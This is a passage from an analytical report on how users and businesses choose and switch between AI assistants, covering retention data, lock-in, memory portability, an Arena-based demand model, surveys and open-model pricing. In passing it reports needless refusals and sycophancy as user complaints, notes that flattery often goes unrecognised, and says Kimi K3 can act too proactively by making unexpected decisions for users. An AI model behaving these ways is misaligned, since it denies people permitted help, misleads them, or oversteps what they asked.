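Nobody seems to have measured the rate at which consumers reconsider their choice (h). About 3.6% of subscribers who paid only for ChatGPT left each month. That probably underestimates how many reconsidered, because it misses those who thought about leaving but stayed.

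Market shares can't settle the question either. By Apptopia's count, ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and January 2026. An h of about 5% would produce that decline if ChatGPT's target share was 20% throughout, as would an h of about 13% if the target was 40% throughout. Both values of h include new users choosing for the first time. The same decline could mean that few people reconsidered and most of them rejected ChatGPT, or that many reconsidered and a large number chose it again.

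Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a random group of users to try several assistants for a week and then choose one. They could estimate the target share from that group's choices, and h from how quickly everyone else moved toward that share.

### Using several models at once

Multi-homing, or using several competing models at the same time, lets people try a new model without giving up the old one. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. Relying on them in this way is a stricter test of multi-homing than the one in Awan and colleagues' survey, which counted anyone who had used at least two assistants in six months.

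People often try an assistant without coming to rely on it. In the month before Zou's survey, 86% of users had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Zou doesn't establish whether habit kept people with ChatGPT or they tried both and preferred it.

Businesses increasingly pay for more than one developer's models. Kharazian (2026) reported in February that 16% of businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. By May, 52% of the businesses that used either company used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

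Multi-homing helps explain how Anthropic grew so quickly despite switching costs. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* shows that the share of businesses paying Anthropic quadrupled in a year, to 34.4%, while OpenAI's share hardly changed. Many businesses evidently added Claude without canceling ChatGPT. Kharazian suggests that different teams may permanently want different models, or that companies may be testing a second supplier before settling on one.

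### Which subscription do people keep?

YipitData's US panel of emailed receipts included 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of December 2025. Six months later, about two thirds still paid for both, while 24.7% paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT.

Among people who had paid for both Claude and ChatGPT and then kept only one, about five times as many kept Claude as kept ChatGPT. People who had paid for both were also less likely to keep ChatGPT than those who had paid only for ChatGPT (72.5% compared with 80.4%).

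This doesn't prove that Claude caused people to leave ChatGPT, as YipitData acknowledges. Some may have bought Claude because they had already decided to leave and wanted a month or two of overlap. If just one in ten did so, and the rest kept ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, 72.4% would have kept it, almost exactly the observed share.

The order in which people subscribed could also matter. People usually start with ChatGPT, so many had probably bought Claude more recently and stopped thinking about their ChatGPT subscription. People who pay for two assistants may also do more programming, where Claude is especially popular. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing people who do similar work but subscribed to the two assistants in opposite orders.

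The receipts can't show how much values mattered either, because the Pentagon dispute, GPT-4o's retirement and the release of several new models all happened in the same six months. YipitData may also have missed some cancellations, which would make retention look higher than it was.

Even if Claude caused the whole difference in retention, the effect on ChatGPT was small. People who paid for both made up only 5.6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the panel, so an extra loss of 7.9 percentage points among them over six months equals about 0.4% of all ChatGPT subscribers in the panel.

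### Defaults and bundles

A default assistant has the most influence on people who never choose another. Its values can spread through distribution alone. Someone who uses Gemini because it came with their phone gets its relatively neutral political answers whether or not they wanted them.

Bundling has a similar effect in offices. The Information reported in mid-2025 that Google had begun including Gemini in Workspace, its office software, and had slightly raised the package's price. Microsoft was offering businesses some Copilot features for free. A company that already has an assistant in its office software may cancel ChatGPT to save money without comparing how the two behave. More businesses were canceling chatbot subscriptions at the time, though The Information only suggested that bundles might be the reason.

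Making an assistant available doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it or pay for it. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* found that only 4.7% of businesses paid for Google's AI in February 2026, even though Google already sells to most of them. But that figure probably misses many businesses that use Gemini through Workspace without paying for it separately.

European regulators are trying to weaken the advantage of defaults. In July 2026, the European Commission announced a binding decision that gives competing assistants the same access to Android features as Gemini (press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). From July 2027, people will be able to start a competitor's assistant by voice and have it book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat app. About 60% of EU users have an Android device. Google is challenging the requirements in court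 (Sood, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, 2026).

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed making people choose a search service instead. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* describes a screen that would appear when someone sets up a new Android device or the Chrome browser, and again each year. Users could skip the annual reminders but not the first screen. AI assistants could be listed if they met the criteria for a search service. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026.

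In the example with a target of 60%, a yearly reminder that made an extra 20% of users reconsider would raise the model's share after one year from 54.6% to 55.7%. The effect could be smaller in practice. The International Center for Law and Economics, which opposes the plan, argues that earlier choice screens for browsers and Android had modest and short-lived effects.

A choice screen can also favor the early leader. If more than 12 services qualified, the CMA would reserve five places for the most popular and fill the other seven at random. The search engine DuckDuckGo says people in France chose it three times as often after it reached the top five.

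### Can users take their memory with them?

Anthropic and Google both offer tools for importing memories from another assistant. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt for getting their old assistant to list everything it has stored about them. They paste the answer into Claude's settings. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* advertises that this takes less than a minute. If the import moved everything in a minute, the $60 switching cost in the earlier example would fall to 50 cents.

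But the import doesn't move everything. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. A programmer might lose little, while someone who used ChatGPT as a confidant could lose most of what mattered to them.

Google's tool lets users upload their full chat history to Gemini as well as a summary of their memories, as *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced in March. The tool excludes work and school accounts and isn't available in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*), so most of the Europeans whom regulators want to help switch can't use it.

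Different models can share a memory without much technical difficulty. In *MIGRO* (2026), researchers moved a memory built with one of Alibaba's Qwen models to a Mistral model and then to one of Google's. Each model answered questions better with the inherited memory than with no memory or with a keyword search of the old conversations. But consumers lack a common format that all the companies support.

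Moving one project to another model can be much easier than moving all the context from a user's past work. *Differentiation and personality in AI models* describes how its writer ran out of Claude Fable usage mid-project and gave the files to GPT-5.6 Sol, which continued the work immediately. But the writer had still not moved many tasks from a personal Claude account to a company one, because it was unclear how to bring all the context along. Switching costs can exist even between two accounts for the same model.

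Importing memories also doesn't transfer the old model's personality. Users can bring their instructions about tone, but the new model may follow them differently. The people who protested against GPT-4o's removal wanted the model itself, which a file of memories couldn't provide.

For companies, interchangeable interfaces can make switching easier, much as memory import does. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) notes that gateways, which let software send requests to different developers' models in the same way, may gradually reduce switching costs. They help less when a company has built its product around one model's special features or has retrained that model on its own data. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will do most of the work of migration. Lock-in would then last only where a company can't export its accumulated data or its partners refuse to move.

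Some companies switch completely when the savings are large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The same paper cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would save about $25 billion a year, and treats the unclaimed savings as evidence of switching costs. Companies may also forgo these savings because they distrust open models or prefer how Claude and ChatGPT behave.

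### Does lock-in preserve the early leader's values?

Lock-in weakens selection on values because users who dislike a model's behavior take longer to leave. Suppose a model that refuses 2% of requests will eventually take 10 points of market share from one that refuses 10%. That shift will lower the average refusal rate by 0.8 points once all users have reconsidered their choice. If 5% of users reconsider each month (h = 5%), the average falls by 0.04 points in the first month and 0.37 in the first year. By contrast, if the developer of a model with half the market cuts its refusal rate by two points, the average falls by one point as soon as users get the new version.

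Developers may also have less reason to fix problems for customers who can't easily leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a formal model of this effect, in which companies monitor the AI they buy but switching costs make it harder to act on what they find.

Inertia can also keep people from discovering values they would like. In Zou's survey, 41% of people who knew about Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Using Claude may have made people trust it more, in which case more people would trust it if they tried it. Or people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to start using it.

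Lock-in protects a developer's market share more than its model's values, though it could also preserve the values of whichever model became popular first. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's personality several times since April 2025, and most users got each new version without having to choose it. An early leader can therefore keep most of its customers even if its model loses its original values.

Businesses that buy access to a model through an API can delay a change in its values by staying on a specific version, but rarely for long unless they have downloaded the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral typically stop serving a version about 16 months after its release. By the time they announce the shutdown date, the version's share of revenue on OpenRouter has typically fallen to 2.5% of its peak.

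The first popular assistant may also have shaped what people expect from later ones. *Differentiation and personality in AI models* credits OpenAI with setting the template for a helpful assistant, careful, accommodating and reluctant to give offense. If users learned to expect that manner and competitors copied it, ChatGPT's early values could outlast its lead even without switching costs.

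## How much do dispositions explain beyond capability and price?

Dispositions clearly affect which answers people prefer, but nobody has measured how much of a model's adoption they explain. The closest attempt, Caoui's *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025), attributes 61% of what the average user gained from better chatbots between 2024 and 2025 to more intelligent models, and the rest to tone, readability and formatting, which are mostly traits of style rather than values. Purchase data show that buyers care a great deal about something besides price and test scores, but dispositions are only one possible explanation.

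### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind votes | Which answer people prefer when they don't know the model | Price, habit, brand, and traits that take weeks to notice |
| Stated reasons | Why people think they chose a model | Influences they don't notice or won't admit |
| Choice experiments | How much of one feature people would give up for another, or for a lower price | Whether they would do so with their own money |
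| Usage logs | What people really used and paid | Why they chose it |

The same person can give different results in blind votes, surveys, and usage data. A programmer might prefer Claude's answers in every blind vote, name quality as the most important reason for choosing an assistant, and still do most of their work with Copilot because their employer pays for it.

These methods also differ in how well they separate one cause from another. In a blind vote, the website picks the two models at random, so people who like Claude are no more likely than others to see its answers. In a choice experiment, the researcher can vary one feature and hold the rest fixed. Usage logs offer neither advantage, because people choose which model to use and the models differ in price, capability, manner and maker. Company A/B tests like OpenAI's randomly assign real users to different versions of a model,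 but those versions often differ in several ways at once.

### Caoui's demand model

Caoui used 241,768 match-ups from LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. They date from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. The analysis uses a more flexible version of the logit model, in which

utility of an answer = taste for style × style of the answer + taste for capability × capability of the model + unmeasured quality of the model + chance

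Style includes the answer's length, readability, tone (positive or negative, assertive or tentative), and use of lists, bold text, tables and emojis. Capability includes an index of benchmark scores, how much text the model can handle at once, and whether it reasons before answering. Voters choose the answer with the higher utility, or "both bad" if neither meets a minimum standard.

Voters' tastes depend on the prompt as well as the person. Someone may want a table when planning a trip but not when asking for a poem. To account for this, Caoui converted each prompt into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, then condensed them into the three that best predicted which traits voters rewarded.

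The estimation has two steps. The first estimates people's style preferences and gives each model a score for everything else. The second checks how closely those scores follow the models' capabilities. The first step uses tens of thousands of votes, but the second compares only about 70 models. If the models with the best benchmark scores also tend to have attractive values, the second step will attribute some of the effect of those values to capability.

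Raising a model's benchmark index by 10 points out of 100 adds about 0.34 to its utility, enough for a typical voter to choose it over an otherwise identical model in 58% of decisive votes. A tentative tone lowers utility by about 0.22 compared with a neutral one, roughly the same as losing six points on the index. A tentative answer would therefore win only 45% of decisive votes against an otherwise identical neutral one.

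Of the measured traits, tentativeness comes closest to a value, because a model may hedge to be honest about what it doesn't know. But the classifier also counted disclaimers and "I don't know" as tentative, so voters may have rejected some of these answers because they were unhelpful.

Voters liked reasoning models less than other models with the same benchmark scores. The penalty was about 0.37, so a reasoning model needed to score almost 11 points higher on the index to be equally popular. Caoui suggests voters disliked waiting, but this is a guess because the data don't include response times. The best reasoning models still ranked near the top overall because their benchmark scores were much higher.

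Almost everyone preferred more intelligent models, but people disagreed more about style. On average, users slightly preferred emojis, but tastes varied so much that the estimates imply about 47% of users disliked them. A developer that looked only at the average would miss that emojis attract some users and repel nearly as many others.

### From votes to demand

Arena voters see both answers before choosing, but people normally pick an assistant before they see what it will write. Caoui therefore assumes that users know each model's usual style for each type of task. Caoui also replaces the Arena's mix of topics with the one reported for ChatGPT, where practical guidance and writing each make up about 28% of conversations and coding less than 5%.

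The next step is to calculate how much a user benefits from having a particular set of models to choose from. In the logit model, apart from a constant, this is

benefit = ln(sum of exp(u) over all available models)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Caoui considers two extremes. In one, users pick the best model for every prompt. In the other, they use one company's models for everything.

If users pick the best model for every prompt, the average benefit rises from 4.60 in July 2024 to 6.35 in July 2025. Caoui estimates that the 2025 benefit would have been 5.66 if the models had kept their capabilities but all written in the average style of 2024. Of the total gain of 1.75, 1.06 (61%) came from the models' capabilities and 0.69 (39%) from their style.

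| Type of task | Share of gain from intelligence, best model for every prompt | Share of gain from intelligence, one company for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 71% | 68% |
| Math | 68% | 66% |
| Writing | 65% | 62% |
| Information seeking | 60% | 57% |
| Casual conversation | 57% | 54% |
| Practical guidance | 56% | 53% |
| All | 61% | 58% |

In coding, where a friendly tone can't make up for a program that doesn't run, style accounts for 29–32% of the gain. It accounts for 44–47% in practical guidance, which includes how-to questions, planning and life advice.

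### Why the 61% doesn't settle the question

Some of the gain credited to intelligence comes from having more models to choose from. Caoui compares 11 models in 2024 with 22 in 2025. In the logit model, doubling the number of equally good models raises the benefit by ln 2, or 0.69, because each additional model gives users another chance at a better answer. If users pick the best model for every prompt, the larger choice accounts for about two thirds of the 1.06 gain and leaves 0.37 for improvements in the models themselves.

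This split is rough because several of the new models were small and lowered the average. But the calculation probably also exaggerates the benefit of variety, because it counts Claude Opus 4 twice, with and without extended reasoning, and few people would compare 22 models before each question.

The measured traits also leave out most values. Positive tone includes some flattery, such as calling a question insightful, but no trait covers whether the model refused, told the truth or took a political side. If newer models won votes by refusing fewer harmless requests, those votes would probably be attributed to intelligence, because the hypothetical comparison changes only style.

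Arena voters don't pay for the models, don't lose their chat history when they prefer a different one, and don't know which company's model wrote the answer. Caoui acknowledges these limits but notes that prices matter less for consumers, because only about 5% of ChatGPT users pay for a subscription. Prices matter much more to a company that pays for every token.

Most importantly, a factor's share of the growth in users' welfare can differ greatly from its share of the change in adoption. Suppose two equally popular models both gain 1 unit of utility from better capability, and one also gains 0.1 from a better tone. Capability then accounts for about 95% of the improvement users enjoy. But because both models gained it equally, it doesn't change their market shares, and tone explains the entire rise from 50% to 52.5% for the model that improved it. Conversely, if every developer made its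 model equally warm, users might be much happier without any of them switching.

### What users say about their assistants

Awan and colleagues collected 388 responses, mostly from technology forums, to a survey about seven assistants. The 45 people who rated Claude gave it an average of 3.80 out of 5 for satisfaction, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78. Gemini averaged 3.51 and Grok 3.50.

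Assistants' dispositions could matter even though their users are similarly satisfied. If people who dislike an assistant's manner leave it, those who remain will be fairly satisfied, however different the assistants are. Switching should be easy for the people in this survey, as 82% had used at least two assistants. How people came to an assistant seems to affect their satisfaction more than which one they use. Those whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had started with another rated it 2.82.

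When the survey asked what frustrated people most, 22.4% of the 170 answers mentioned made-up information. Censorship, which included needless refusals, came second with 15.3%. Another 7.6% mentioned wordiness and 2.9% sycophancy. Censorship, wordiness and sycophancy concern a model's dispositions rather than its abilities, and together they made up about a quarter of the answers, assuming no answer mentioned more than one of them.

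Complaints are only a rough guide to what makes people switch. People may rarely complain about sycophancy because, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest, they often don't recognize flattery. Refusals are obvious, so they will come up more often than flattery in a survey of complaints even if both affect use equally.

Grok's users gave the clearest sign that a value can attract people. They rated its content policy as their most important reason for using it, at 3.69 out of 5, and no other assistant's users rated content policy as highly. ChatGPT's users rated its interface as their top reason (4.06), well above the quality of its answers (3.55). An interface is neither a capability nor a disposition of the model, so some apparent loyalty to a model may be loyalty to a well-designed app.

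However, only 26 people rated Grok, so its 3.69 rating has a margin of error of about half a point. Nearly 80% of the respondents used AI daily, and people who answer surveys about AI on Reddit probably care more than most about what a chatbot refuses to do. Awan and colleagues used a convenience sample of people who chose to respond, so their percentages can't be applied to the general public.

### Trust, tasks and privacy

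Zou's survey represents ordinary users better because its respondents were weighted to match the age and education of American AI users. Only 7% of them used Claude as their main assistant, but Claude was used for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39% and well ahead of Gemini's 15%. Copilot's share was about twice as high for work as for personal tasks, and employers or schools provided most of its paid plans.

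Capability explains Claude's niche better than values do. People used Claude much more for coding than for companionship, where one would expect its personality to matter more. Copilot's niche probably has more to do with who pays for it.

Trust in AI assistants doesn't match their market share. Among people who ranked both assistants in each pair, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted Claude more than Gemini. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for eight times as many people as Claude. Either trust has little influence on the choice of a main assistant, or other factors such as habit and price easily outweigh it.

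Zou also ran a choice experiment to put a price on three features of an assistant. Respondents made six choices between hypothetical plans that differed in monthly price, whether people at the company could read their conversations, whether the company trained models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
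| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

Human review and training are company policies rather than dispositions of a model, but the same method could put a price on a disposition. Each extra dollar a month lowered the chance that people would choose a plan by about one percentage point. At that rate, a trait that raised the chance from 50% to 52.5% would be worth about $2.50 a month, half as much as in the earlier illustration.

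These values are probably more reliable as a ranking than as prices. Respondents weren't spending their own money, and the estimates leave out choices in which they rejected both plans. A disposition would also be harder to describe than a privacy policy. Most people understand "no one reads your conversations", but they would have to use a model that is "10% more cautious" for a while to know whether they liked it.

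### Why pay more for a closed model?

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used OpenRouter's usage logs from May to September 2025 to study what buyers actually spent money on. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. The open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

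Some popular closed models were worse and more expensive than open alternatives. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test and a coding test at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

Nagle and Yue then compared models while adjusting for price and benchmark scores. Open models had roughly 63–88% less usage than similar closed ones. They also calculated that moving work from closed models to better, cheaper open ones would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57–80%. Applying the middle estimate of about 71% to a $35.1 billion market gave the roughly $25 billion a year in unclaimed savings that Taboga later cited.

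They suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand, lack of information and aversion to foreign models might explain the gap in usage, but their data can't separate these explanations. They don't claim that openness causes the gap or that the customers are irrational.

Closed models may also have better capabilities that the tests miss. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of their most impressive gains feel "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". *State of AI* suggests that people use closed models for high-value tasks, where a small difference in reliability would be worth paying for. If a task uses 5,000 tokens, the average closed model costs about 0.8 cents more than the average open one. The closed model is worth the extra money if it prevents one more mistake per hundred tasks and each mistake costs more than about 80 cents.

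A model's country of origin may also explain why customers neglected better and cheaper open models, since most of them were Chinese. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B was an American exception. If customers neglected it as much as equally good Chinese models, distrust of China could not be the main reason.

Dispositions could also explain some of the gap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out that models with similar benchmark scores differ in their initiative, caution and willingness to make assumptions. Moonshot AI has acknowledged that its open model Kimi K3 can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous, making unexpected decisions for the user. If a company rejected Kimi K3 because of this disposition, a usage log would show only that it used another model.

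The effect of dispositions could also be larger than the gap, which only compares open models as a group with closed models as a group. If customers chose Claude over GPT-4.1 because of how Claude behaved, the gap wouldn't show it, because both models are closed.

Later figures suggest that the preference for closed models was less durable than it looked. By Taboga's count, the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. That share probably would not have fallen so quickly if customers had mainly been paying for those models' distinctive behavior.

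But few customers may have abandoned them. Their weekly use almost tripled over the same six months, while total use grew almost eightfold, so much of the drop in their share came from new work going to other models. Their share of spending probably fell much less. If prices were the same as in 2025 and all the other tokens went to open models, a 23% share of tokens would bring in about 71% of the revenue.

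### A study that would isolate a disposition

A developer could measure how a disposition affects adoption by training two versions of one model that differ only in that disposition, such as a tendency to refuse borderline medical questions. The developer would first check that both versions perform equally well on tasks neither refuses and write at the same speed and length. Otherwise, a difference in adoption could be due to capability or cost rather than caution.

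The developer would then assign each account to one version at random for at least six months. Assigning a version to each message would hide the effect on loyalty, because every user would get both versions. The developer would mainly measure how many people were still active or paying at the end, and how much of their AI work they gave to competitors. It can't see the work that goes to competitors, so it would need to survey users or get their consent to collect data from other apps.

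Users would say before the study how cautious they wanted an assistant to be, so that opposite reactions to caution wouldn't cancel out unnoticed. Randomly assigning discounts to some users would also show how large a price cut affects retention as much as the change in caution does.

The study would have to be large. If about 80% of subscribers normally stay for six months, detecting a change of one percentage point would take about 25,000 subscribers per version, and detecting a change of a tenth of a point would take about 2.5 million. (Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real change and the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm.) OpenAI or Google could recruit 2.5 million subscribers per version, but few academic researchers could.

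Awan and colleagues propose a more modest approach: following users for 6–12 months with repeated choice experiments and, with their consent, usage logs. This could show whether people who complain about refusals later leave. But without random assignment, it would be hard to tell whether the refusals made them leave or whether people who ask risky questions switch more often anyway.

Even the large experiment would measure only how users respond to the model they are given. It would miss new customers drawn by a model's reputation, and it couldn't show what would happen if competitors copied the change. A platform that offers several companies' models could study reputation's effect by randomly showing or hiding the developer's name. If the cautious version did better only when the name was shown, users would be responding to the developer's reputation as well as the model's caution.
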